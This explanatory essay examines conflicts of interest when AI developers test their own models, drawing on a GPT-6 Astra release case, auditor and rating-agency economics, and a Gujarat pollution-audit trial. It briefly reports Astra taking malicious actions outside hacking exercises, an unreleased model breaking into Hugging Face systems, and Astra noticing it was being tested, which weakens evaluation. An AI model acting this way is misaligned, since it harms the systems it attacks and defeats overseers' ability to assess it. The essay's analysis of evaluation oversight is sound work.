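# Conflicts of interest when AI developers control the evaluation of their own models

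## Who tests frontier AI models, and what it means to control the tester

A frontier developer is a company or institute that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Before releasing a model, the developer's staff run tests, called evaluations, for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for bad behaviour, such as lying to users. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an evaluator typically gives the model a series of questions or staged scenarios and analyses its responses.

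Developers do most of this work internally. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a two-stage process run by internal teams. They first measure whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, they add safeguards and test whether those work. Outsiders may complement the internal work but do not replace it, and developers decide when and how deeply to involve them.

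The company that wants to sell the model also judges whether it is safe to sell. Anyone who judges a question while standing to gain from one of the answers has a conflict of interest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call the developers' conflict structural, since the same firm pursues capability, speed and market position while deciding when its own system is too risky to release. A conflict of interest is not misconduct, and a person who has one may still judge honestly.

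### One model, from first test to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its path shows who decides what.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas, each with a High and a Critical level: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI chose the areas, wrote the levels and selects the tests. For each automated test, it also sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the level. OpenAI's reviewers weigh the score against everything else they know before deciding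 whether it has.

Those reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. Staff send the group one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and nobody outside the company's management and board has a vote. But OpenAI has said that company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so the committee starts from management's account.

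In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It was also dealing with a breach in which another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was by then rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version required it to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards fit for that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had such a model, but it was now doing so after building one that might qualify. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on September 1, reported that the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, rated the model Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

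OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating, the worst grade on its own scale and one that no earlier model had received, and held the product back while it strengthened the safeguards. This counts against the view that firms always rate their own models leniently. The severe rating may be partly due to how clear the evidence was, since Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, then needed 12 more to adapt it to the official release. Whether the safeguards suffice is much more open to interpretation, and on that question OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the public a summary of an internal report that stays private.

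The biology tests show how much discretion the developer has. OpenAI had been using three tests for the Critical level. It retired two, added three, and set the new thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, while acknowledging that such thresholds are difficult to set. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four current tests. On the one OpenAI kept, which involves predicting how well altered virus shells will package their contents, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI had decent reasons for the change. In one old test, for example, a variable name revealed how many correct answers to look for. The change also did not affect the outcome, since Astra fell short on both retired tests too. But the same company replaced the tests, set the new thresholds and graded the result, so an outsider who sees only the grade cannot tell whether the tests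 were changed to improve them or to suit the company.

Outsiders came in late and briefly. OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations", and OpenAI did the selecting. Under the 2025 framework it seeks outside tests only where it deems that a release warrants them. The testers it named for Astra included:

- the UK AI Security Institute, a government body
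- Apollo Research, which looks for deception
- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit
- the security companies Irregular and Gray Swan

Apollo had three days. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to five business days and got four. Under the evaluators' own voluntary standard, AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The UK institute was also short of time and could not complete its tests of how easily Astra might evade monitors while working as an agent.

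The last step is the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. OpenAI published Astra's on the day of release, so the public could read the full evidence only after the company had decided to release the model. OpenAI wrote the whole card, including the passages on what outsiders found, and it included unfavorable findings. In 60 of 499 runs of simulated hacking exercises, the UK institute saw Astra take malicious actions outside the exercise. The instructions for these exercises did not mention internet access. Some testers also publish their own reports, such as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Governments have begun to write rules for this process, and OpenAI (2026) has published a second framework that sets its practices beside Californian and European requirements.

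### Assessors, regulators and the words for them

An assessor measures or certifies a firm's product or conduct, and can be the firm's own staff, a hired company or a state body. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which is confirming that a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which is measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. They reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for outsiders who do both with deep access to non-public information, and wrote in January 2026 that such auditing did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators at that time had the same access as an ordinary user.

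Evaluators of AI models differ in how closely they are tied to the developer. In a self-run evaluation, the developer designs and runs the test and reports the result. A developer-affiliated evaluator is an outside tester that the developer partly owns, funds, pays or supplies with something it depends on, such as early access to models. A state-linked evaluator belongs to, or takes direction from, a government that also owns, funds or promotes AI developers. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer with access like that of employees. Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026. Some reformers want independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license or designate to check AI systems against stated criteria.

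Any of these assessors can be wrong. The direct way to find out is a backcheck, in which an independent party repeats the measurement and compares the two results.

In industries that have regulators, the regulators oversee the assessors. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Regulatory forbearance is narrower and occurs when a regulator decides not to act on a violation it knows of or could easily establish. Capture can lead to forbearance, but so can a shortage of lawyers or fear of bankrupting a firm the country needs.

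### Three failures that look alike from outside

Suppose a law bars the release of any model that scores above 60 on a test of hacking ability, and a thorough tester would give a certain model 70. If that model is released anyway, at least three things could have gone wrong.

The assessor may have been too lenient, reporting 55 because it chose easy tasks, stopped early, or resolved doubts in the developer's favour. A backcheck would expose this because the second tester would get 70.

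Oversight can also be weak, meaning that the regulator misses violations because the evidence it receives is poor or biased. A lenient assessor can cause this, but a regulator can miss just as much with an honest one. Apollo found little misbehaviour in Astra, but the model voiced awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 51% at the maximum. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. No one had distorted the findings, yet an official who read only the low rates would have learned almost nothing.

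In the remaining case, the regulator has seen the 70 and allows the release anyway. This is regulatory forbearance, which better testing will not fix.

People often call all of these failures "capture" and so choose the wrong remedy. Replacing the assessor doesn't help if an official has already decided to ignore the problem, and a tougher official is little use if every report shows 55. A backcheck can show leniency, but showing forbearance requires records of what the regulator knew and when. Weak oversight is hard to distinguish from forbearance in practice, because a regulator that would rather not know can avoid asking. The definition of forbearance includes the words "could easily establish" to cover that case.

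### The levers of control

A firm can control its assessor without owning it or dictating a word of the report. There are eight main levers.

- *Ownership.* An owner appoints the assessor's managers and can replace them. With internal test teams the developer has this lever in full, as their employer.
- *Choice of assessor.* A firm that picks its own testers can pass over the ones with a name for severity.
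- *Payment.* SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and refuses any funding that depends on the results. Payment can also come in kind. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, gets the use of developers' products without paying for all the computing power, and has disclosed that this, along with its work on unreleased models, gives it a reason to keep relations cordial. It says that it takes no other payment from them.
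- *Access.* The developer settles which version the tester sees, for how long, and with which protections switched off. For an earlier model, GPT-5.5, SecureBio had pre-release versions from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the filter on biological content disabled, which let it measure what the model could do without that filter. Apollo had no view of the reasoning of Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so for some comparisons it had to fall back on GPT-5.5.
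- *Scope.* Outside assessments of AI concentrate on what models can do and, increasingly, on how they tend to behave. Brundage and colleagues found comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk or to their safety culture.
- *The pass mark.* Whoever sets the threshold can decide the outcome without touching the measurement.
- *Publication.* This covers who writes the report, who sees a draft and who may cut it. SecureBio shows its reports to developers in advance so that they can mark confidential business information, but gives them no authority to remove unfavourable findings.
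- *Future work.* OpenAI used four private organizations, which it did not name, to attack Astra's safeguards, and described long relationships in which testers learn its systems and sharpen their methods. That is a real gain. It also means that the testers have something to lose.

A tester that refuses a developer's money still needs access to the developer's model, so a rule that only banned payment would leave the developer with most of its control over the tester. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

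### Six arrangements

The levers come bundled in a handful of recurring arrangements, most of them far older than AI.

| Arrangement | Outside AI | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| The firm tests itself | Banks that estimate their own risk under capital rules | OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra |
| The firm's employees certify on the regulator's behalf | Boeing staff who approved parts of the 737 MAX for the US Federal Aviation Administration | No exact case; the nearest is the EU AI Act, under which many providers of high-risk systems declare their own compliance |
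| The firm hires the assessor | Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen | Anthropic and Accenture |
| The firm or its shareholders own the assessor | Moody's, when it rates companies in which its own large shareholders invest | Scale AI, which ranks models on public leaderboards and in which Meta bought a 49% stake |
| The state owns both firm and assessor | The Nuclear Power Corporation of India and India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board | Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds models and runs the OpenCompass tests |
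| One state body both promotes and regulates | Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, for nuclear power until 2012 | The US Department of Commerce, which promotes AI exports, controls exports of advanced chips and houses the federal centre that tests models |

The European entry fits only loosely. A Boeing engineer who signed for the aviation agency used authority the agency had delegated, whereas a European provider signs in its own name and a regulator may later disagree. The two state arrangements also differ from the rest, because the conflict can exist without any company exerting pressure. The government may have given a ministry the jobs of both promoting and regulating an industry from the start, even if the industry never captured it.

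## Why a controlled assessor is lenient and a regulator lets it pass

A firm that hires, pays or owns its assessor rarely has to ask for a lenient report, because assessors know that a harsh one would hurt their own interests. Economists have modelled this calculation, but psychologists doubt that most assessors make it consciously and think the pressure also biases the judgment of honest people. Why a regulator would tolerate lenient reports is a separate and mostly political question.

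### The assessor's calculation

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. An assessor has tested a client's product and found it over the limit. It can report the truth, or it can shade the report so that the product passes. Five quantities decide which pays better:

- V, the future business from this client that a truthful report would cost the assessor
- G, what the firm gains if the product passes
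- s, the assessor's share in that gain
- q, the chance that someone detects a shaded report
- L, what the assessor loses if that happens

The assessor reports truthfully when its expected loss from shading is at least as large as its gain:

qL ≥ V + sG

Suppose an assessor with no share in the firm gains 100 (V) by writing a lenient report, and faces a penalty of 300 (L) with a 0.2 chance of detection (q). Its expected loss is 60, which is less than its gain, so it writes the lenient report. Deterring it would take a penalty of at least 500 or at least a one-in-three chance of detection.

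Backchecks raise q, the chance of detection. If a regulator repeats a quarter of all measurements at random and always spots a shaded one, q rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Assignment removes V, because the client has no contract to withhold when the regulator picks the assessor and pays it a flat fee. Ownership increases the incentive to be lenient. In the table, a part-owned assessor receives a quarter of a gain of 400.

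| Arrangement | Expected loss (qL) | Gain from shading (V + sG) | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client hires the assessor | 60 | 100 | Shaded |
| Client hires it, with backchecks | 120 | 100 | Truthful |
| Regulator assigns it | 60 | 0 | Truthful |
| Part-owned, client hires it | 60 | 200 | Shaded |
| Part-owned, with backchecks | 120 | 200 | Shaded |
| Part-owned, regulator assigns it | 60 | 100 | Shaded |
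| Part-owned, assigned, with backchecks | 120 | 100 | Truthful |

Either reform alone is enough to deter the hired assessor, but the part-owned one needs both. If its stake in the client were worth more than 300, even certain detection would not deter it. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed V, q and L together for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat by assigning auditors to firms, paying them centrally, backchecking their work and paying them for accuracy.

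For an AI tester that takes no fees, V is the value of access to the developer's next model. Assigning testers to developers therefore reduces V to zero only if the developer can't refuse the tester it is assigned.

A developer can also pay its assessor in secret. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole modelled an organisation with three members: a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent for the principal. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the agent's job is easier than it looks, and can hide this proof but cannot forge any. The agent does better if the principal never learns, since it can then collect generous pay for little effort. So it offers the supervisor part of the surplus to report finding nothing. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the agent would pay to hide it. In the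 inequality, the bribe is another way to give the assessor a share of G, and Tirole's remedy amounts to paying the assessor for bad news, which a flat fee doesn't do.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a deal made before the search, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look, so the supervisor has no bad result to hide. They show that the principal can ignore such deals where supervision is cheap and likely to find something. Testing an AI model for a rare dangerous ability can be neither cheap nor likely to find it. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, or because the tester gave it poor tools and little time.

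### Shopping for a rating

Credit rating agencies grade debt by how likely it is to default, and the company that issues the debt usually pays them. In April 2007 an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote in an email that a product "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) opens with this email and then models how an agency becomes that lenient.

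In their model, an investment is good or bad with equal probability, and only bad investments can default. The agency posts a fee, receives an imperfect signal of the investment's quality, and shows the seller its proposed rating. The seller then decides whether to buy the rating and publish it. No seller pays for a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. If it proposes a good rating despite a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors find out and ignore its ratings from then on. The agency therefore tells the truth only when its fee is smaller than the chance of exposure times the future profits it would lose. This is the same comparison as qL against V, with the fee in place of V.

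Rating inflation gets worse in booms, because fewer defaults expose it and more investors take ratings at face value. It also gets worse when the client is large or returns often. Under a broad range of assumptions, the market works less well with two agencies than with one, because the seller can look at both ratings and publish only the better. This result depends on enough investors not treating a missing rating as a warning, since otherwise the seller would gain little by hiding one.

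Shopping for an assessor also works when every assessor is honest. Suppose a plant pollutes more than the law allows, and the excess equals one standard deviation of the measurement error. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest assessor will get a reading under the limit 16% of the time by chance. Now suppose the plant hires three honest assessors and submits only the lowest reading. Each has an 84% chance of catching the violation, so the chance that all three catch it is 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or about 60%. The plant passes the other 40% of the time. With five assessors it passes 58% of the time, and with ten, 82%.

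This is possible because the measurements are noisy. If the measurement error were half as large, a single assessor would pass the plant about 2% of the time, and at least one of three would pass it about 7% of the time. Bolton and colleagues cite two other models in which noisier information makes it easier for sellers to shop for a favorable rating, even though the agencies are perfectly truthful.

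A regulator that audited the assessors would find nothing wrong, since each one's readings are right on average. The bias arises because the plant chooses which reading to submit, and the lowest of three is, on average, 0.85 standard deviations below the truth. Punishing assessors therefore doesn't help. Assigning an assessor does, because the plant gets only one reading and must submit it. Requiring the plant to disclose every reading it obtains also works. Bolton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a 2008 settlement that made issuers pay rating agencies upfront, whatever the rating. In their model, upfront payment removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but the issuer can still withhold a rating it dislikes, so they add mandatory disclosure. They also want someone to oversee the agencies' methods, since an agency that has already been paid has less reason to do careful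 work.

An AI developer can shop for a favorable result without hiring outside testers. Its staff can test several versions of a model, with several sets of instructions and several grading methods, and publish the run that looks best. A disclosure rule that applied only to outside testers would not cover this.

### Bias that the assessor doesn't notice

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that deliberate corruption is the exception among auditors. The usual problem, they argue, is "moral seduction", in which pressures build up so gradually that professionals don't realise they are slanting their conclusions. On this view, most auditors don't fit the models of bribery and inflated ratings, which assume that the assessor knows what its evidence shows and decides whether to report it.

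People with a stake in an answer look for evidence that supports it, and scrutinize contrary evidence more harshly when they cannot ignore it. They are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. This matters for auditors, whose job is to accept or reject accounts the client has prepared. It would matter just as much for an outside expert who reviews a developer's safety report instead of running new tests.

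Small concessions then grow. In the first year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice at the limit of what the rules allow. The next year the client goes slightly past that limit, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it in time. By the fourth, both are hiding what they have done. People tend to risk a larger loss rather than accept a certain one, and at every step honesty would bring a certain and immediate loss of income and standing, while going along brings only a chance of disgrace later.

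Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether biased assessors believe what they say by comparing people's public statements with their private judgments. Affiliation with an interested party shifted both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. Someone who was merely flattering a client would have made an unbiased judgment in private.

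If this is right, a large L does little, because a person who doesn't think she is shading a report has no reason to fear being caught. Max Bazerman, a co-author of both papers, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in his testimony, *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, to forget about training and sanctions and remove the conflict itself. This probably goes too far. The 2006 article recommends making auditors answer to people whose expertise they respect and whose opinions they can't guess, since that pushes them to criticise their own reasoning. A backcheck also corrects a biased number even if the assessor didn't know it was biased.

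The field evidence in 2006 was weaker than the theory. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that they had only indirect evidence that a client's power to hire and fire worsens audits. Studies of whether consulting fees bias auditors had found mixed results. The paper also explains why such evidence is hard to get. In 2000 the commission's members looked for an email or memo proving that an auditor had sold an opinion. The industry pointed out that nobody had found one, but an auditor who is sincerely biased never writes such a memo.

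### The regulator's calculation

A regulator that suspects assessors are being lenient could order backchecks, assign the assessors itself or punish the firms. The best-known explanation of why it may not is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which then works mainly in the industry's favour, and that burdensome rules are the exception. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that people now associate Stigler's article with "regulatory capture", although it never uses the phrase.

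Stigler argued that an industry can use the state's power to coerce to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. A few firms share the gains, so each has good reason to fight for them, while the costs are spread over millions of people who each lose too little to make it worth finding out. Quotas on imported oil, for example, cost American consumers some $5 billion a year, and Stigler thought that an informed public would have voted them down. But a politician who refuses favours to ten industries will face all ten working to elect someone else. In return for favours, an industry provides votes and resources such as campaign money, and regulators act as their political supporters want. Stigler therefore saw no point in preaching to the commissioners who regulated the railways. He thought their decisions would change only if different people supported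 them and they gained less by serving the railways.

Stigler's evidence was mixed. State limits on truck weight fitted his theory well, since they were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where trucks threatened the railways less. His results on which occupations obtained licensing laws were weak, and more than half of the estimates were not statistically significant. A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later lists overclaiming first among the article's faults. Stigler was also explaining why industries want regulation, rather than why officials fail to enforce it.

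Capture can even make rules stricter. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of the theory, in which rules with real safety benefits can still favour big firms. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, requires trials that large drug companies can afford far more easily than small ones can. A leading AI developer might welcome expensive compulsory tests for the same reason.

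Stigler's reasoning carries over to enforcement through a second condition. Let e be the strength of the regulator's evidence, measured as the chance that a case would succeed. Let B be the benefit it expects from success, and C the political cost of bringing the case. The regulator acts when:

eB ≥ C

Suppose again, for illustration, that B is 200 and C is 80. With an accurate report, e might be 0.9, and the regulator acts because eB is 180, which is more than 80. With a shaded report, e might be 0.3, so eB is only 60 and the regulator does not act. Better evidence solves that problem. But if the firm has powerful friends and C is 250, the regulator will not act even when proof is certain, which is pure forbearance.

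The two conditions also affect each other. An assessor's loss when caught, L, includes the regulator's penalty, so a regulator that never acts lowers L and makes shading safer. Shading then lowers e, which gives the regulator another reason not to act. This seems to have happened with Gujarat's pollution regulator. According to Duflo and colleagues, it considered the audits too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave most of them only a pro forma review.

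### When the state owns the firm

Public ownership changes the regulator's incentives most. *State-Owned Enterprises, Soft Budget Constraints and the Owner-Regulator Syndrome* (Davis and Keiding, 2002) uses the term "owner-regulators" for institutions that must discipline state firms while owning part of them. An owner-regulator can face both the political pressures that Stigler described and the ordinary temptations of a shareholder. Davis and Keiding argue that tougher financial discipline may not change its behaviour much, and can backfire.

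Officials may also let a model pass to protect their careers. *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* (Guriev, 2018) argues that governments hold on to state firms that perform badly because giving them up would force the officials in charge to recognise the loss and their own failure. They keep the firm going instead and hope for a recovery. Guriev was writing about financial losses, but an official who had championed a national AI laboratory would be in the same position if its model turned out to be unsafe.

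The usual penalties also have less force against firms that the government controls. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) warns of "intra-governmental friction" when regulators bring cases against these firms, and adds that their managers may have no reason to fear takeover or bankruptcy. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, argue that public bodies have more incentive than private firms to fight a regulator through political channels, and that the political cost of punishing a fellow agency matters most to the regulator.

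Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private bodies under two US environmental laws and found that the public ones complied less, which suggests that the friction outweighs any advantages of government ownership. One could argue for the opposite result, because a government suffers some of the harm that its own firm causes, has less need of the profit, and can order the managers to comply.

### The case for letting firms assess themselves

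Critics usually underrate the case for self-assessment, which begins with knowledge of the model. The developer's staff have watched it through training and know what earlier versions could do and which tools and instructions bring out its abilities. Moore and colleagues report the argument that people with a vested interest are often also the ones who know the subject best, but doubt that this makes their conflicts harmless. In tests for dangerous abilities, such knowledge can matter more than independence. An outsider who has three days with an unfamiliar model may fail to draw out an ability that its makers would have found, and so report less danger than a biased insider would.

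Insiders can also work faster. They can test a half-trained model and change it while changes are still easy, whereas an outsider needs a contract, an account and usually a finished product. Opponents of leaving standards to the state argue similarly that officials understand these systems less well than the laboratories do and that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sets out this argument before criticising the conclusion usually drawn from it. Outside evaluation also adds a security risk, since every outsider with deep access is another route by which a model, or a working method of attack, could leak.

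The firm also has its own interest in being honest. A firm that assesses itself has no client to please, so V is zero, but it keeps the whole gain, so s is 1. It reports truthfully when qL is at least G, so with G at 400 and q at 0.2, it needs at least 2,000 to lose. A company with a famous name, years of future sales and exposure to lawsuits may have far more than that. The small hired assessor in the first example had only 300 to lose and shaded its report. On these numbers, the large firm is more trustworthy. OpenAI's decision to give GPT-6 Astra the worst grade on its own scale is consistent with this.

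Moore and colleagues reply that lawsuits are distant and uncertain while the rewards for going along are immediate. A 1995 US law, which the accounting industry supported, also reduced auditors' liability in a securities fraud from potentially all of the damage to only their own share. And an employee's interests differ from the company's. Arthur Andersen had a reputation to protect and an internal Professional Standards Group to protect it, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

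So self-assessment should work when errors come to light quickly, people can trace them to the firm, and the firm can pay for the damage. It also helps if the measurement leaves little to judgment and the testers don't answer to the people who want to sell the product. A phone maker's claims about battery life meet most of these conditions, since customers can check them within a week. A developer's claims about how well its model writes code come fairly close. But its claim that the model could not help someone start an epidemic falls well short, because an error might never show, or might show years later with no clear link to the model, and the harm could exceed everything the company owns. A firm can't lose more than it has, so L stops growing where the danger becomes most serious.

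AI Frontiers therefore proposes mandatory liability insurance, which would make insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. An insurer also wants the developer's business, so V doesn't disappear, but a lenient assessment could cost it a large payout. Insurance works better for harms that courts can trace and price than for the epidemic.

### Predictions

Developers benefit from high usefulness scores, which help sell the model, and from low danger scores, which spare them safeguards, delays and the attention of regulators. If control over the tests biases the results, usefulness scores should tend to fall and danger scores should tend to rise when an equally capable outsider repeats the tests. Carelessness would instead produce errors in both directions on each kind of test. The bias should also be larger for danger, because customers check usefulness every day and a developer can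 get a low danger score simply by testing half-heartedly.

Some abilities are both selling points and hazards. Skill at finding software flaws helps sell a security product but counts as a danger in a safety report, so one could compare how hard the same company tries to elicit it in each setting. A frightening score can also advertise a powerful model, so the bias toward low scores should be strongest where a high score triggers an expensive obligation and weakest where it costs the developer nothing.

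Shading and shopping should both cause reported results to cluster just on the safe side of a threshold, especially when the test is noisy or open to interpretation. Only shopping would also leave unpublished runs with worse results. If leniency is a calculated choice, the same assessor should report more severely once backchecks begin, penalties increase, or the client can no longer dismiss it. If the bias is unconscious, heavier penalties should have little effect, and the developer's private records should be as optimistic as its published ones.

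A test of regulators' leniency should compare state-owned firms with other firms when the evidence on file is equally strong. If state-owned firms escape penalties only because the reports about them are poor, they should then be penalized as often as the others. If they are still penalized less, the likely reason is that acting against them is politically risky.

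## Experiments that changed who chose, paid or ran the assessor

Comparing the reports of hired and independent assessors proves little by itself. Heavily polluting plants may seek out lenient auditors, and a regulator may send its own inspectors to plants it already suspects, so the two sets of reports could differ even if every assessor were honest. Showing that control causes leniency requires changing who controls the assessor while keeping what is assessed the same. Researchers made this change in India to test its effect. Governments in China and the United States made it for their own reasons, and researchers studied the results.

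### The audit market in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping effluent into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by making highly polluting plants file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent the results to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

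The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for a false report. But Duflo and colleagues found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

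The researchers ran their trial with the board in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
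- Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, typically ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at plants under the old system. The researchers used the results to measure how honest the ordinary audits were. These results never reached the board and affected nobody's pay.

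### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for dust from a boiler stack was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When the colleges measured the same stacks, 59% were over the limit and 19% were in that range.

Economists call such a pile-up "bunching". It can be a sign of bias, but true readings can also bunch just under the limit. This can happen when plants spend as little as possible on filters, or when an industry has persuaded a captured regulator to set a limit that most plants could just meet. In Gujarat the true readings did not bunch, so the bunching came from the auditors.

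The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the audits had. An auditor who only wanted to protect dirty clients would have had no reason to hide a clean plant's good result. Many auditors seem to have skipped the measurement and written down a figure just below the limit, which saved money and was unlikely to attract attention.

Across eight air and water pollutants, the backchecks found 56% of readings at old-system plants within the limits, while the auditors reported 85%. So auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as compliant. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%, but did not end false reporting. For dust, 39% of the audits under the new system still fell in the narrow band, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

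### The same auditors under two sets of rules

Attracting better auditors can't explain the new system's results. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 out of 42 in the first year and 15 out of 34 in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new system, and the difference across all firms was 15 points. A stricter version of the check, which also subtracts the backcheck from each audit reading, finds a difference in the same direction but is less certain, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

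The Gujarat trial bears on whether leniency is a calculated choice or, as Bazerman and others argued, an unconscious bias. The audit firms reported fairly accurately at some plants and shaded their reports at others, which looks like calculation. So does selling an audit for less than the readings cost. But the trial doesn't refute Bazerman, because random assignment also weakened the tie between auditor and client, which is close to his own remedy. There is also little room for self-deception in a dust reading, and much more when an assessor has to interpret a company's accounts or an AI model's ambiguous behaviour.

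A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations. This difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The researchers argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also very high.

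Nearly all of the improvement came from roughly the dirtiest fifth of readings, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because plants had little to fear from an accurate report unless they polluted heavily. Closure notices and orders to cut off a plant's utilities made up less than 10% of the board's actions when its own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, and more than 70% when they found it above ten times the limit.

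### Four changes at once

The trial can't show which part of the new system caused the results, because every plant under that system got all the parts together. Testing each part separately would have taken many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that the parts would work alone. If the regulator assigned auditors but never checked their work, a plant could bribe its auditor. If the regulator checked the work but let plants choose their auditors, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency. And if it assigned auditors but set their fee too low, they would skip the measurements.

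When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, after falling through the first year. But the researchers introduced the bonus everywhere at the same time, so they can't rule out another cause. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at old-system plants after a college had recently backchecked one of their clients there, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

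Proposals to pool the funding of AI evaluators would copy only the central fund, and the trial gives no evidence that a central fund works without the other changes.

### Twice as many inspections

The researchers also tested a more obvious remedy, sending more government inspectors. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the trial's funder, gives preliminary results. The project hired recently retired board staff and roughly doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants, from two a year to four. The board cited these plants for more violations and threatened them with closure more often. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero.

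The margin of error on the audit result runs from about 0.02 to 0.4, which includes the 0.1 estimated for inspections, so we can't conclude from these results that honest audits work and extra inspections don't.

The researchers at first attributed the weak result to the many steps between inspection and punishment. An inspection may lead to a letter, then a citation, then a threat of closure, and a plant can wait to see whether the board will follow through. On this reading, more evidence did little good because the board already had enough but was reluctant to act on it.

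Five years later, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) revised their explanation in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, concluding that the extra inspections had gone to the wrong plants. The trial had required the board to assign these inspections at random, and they found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the board targeted itself. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimated that a targeted inspection cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

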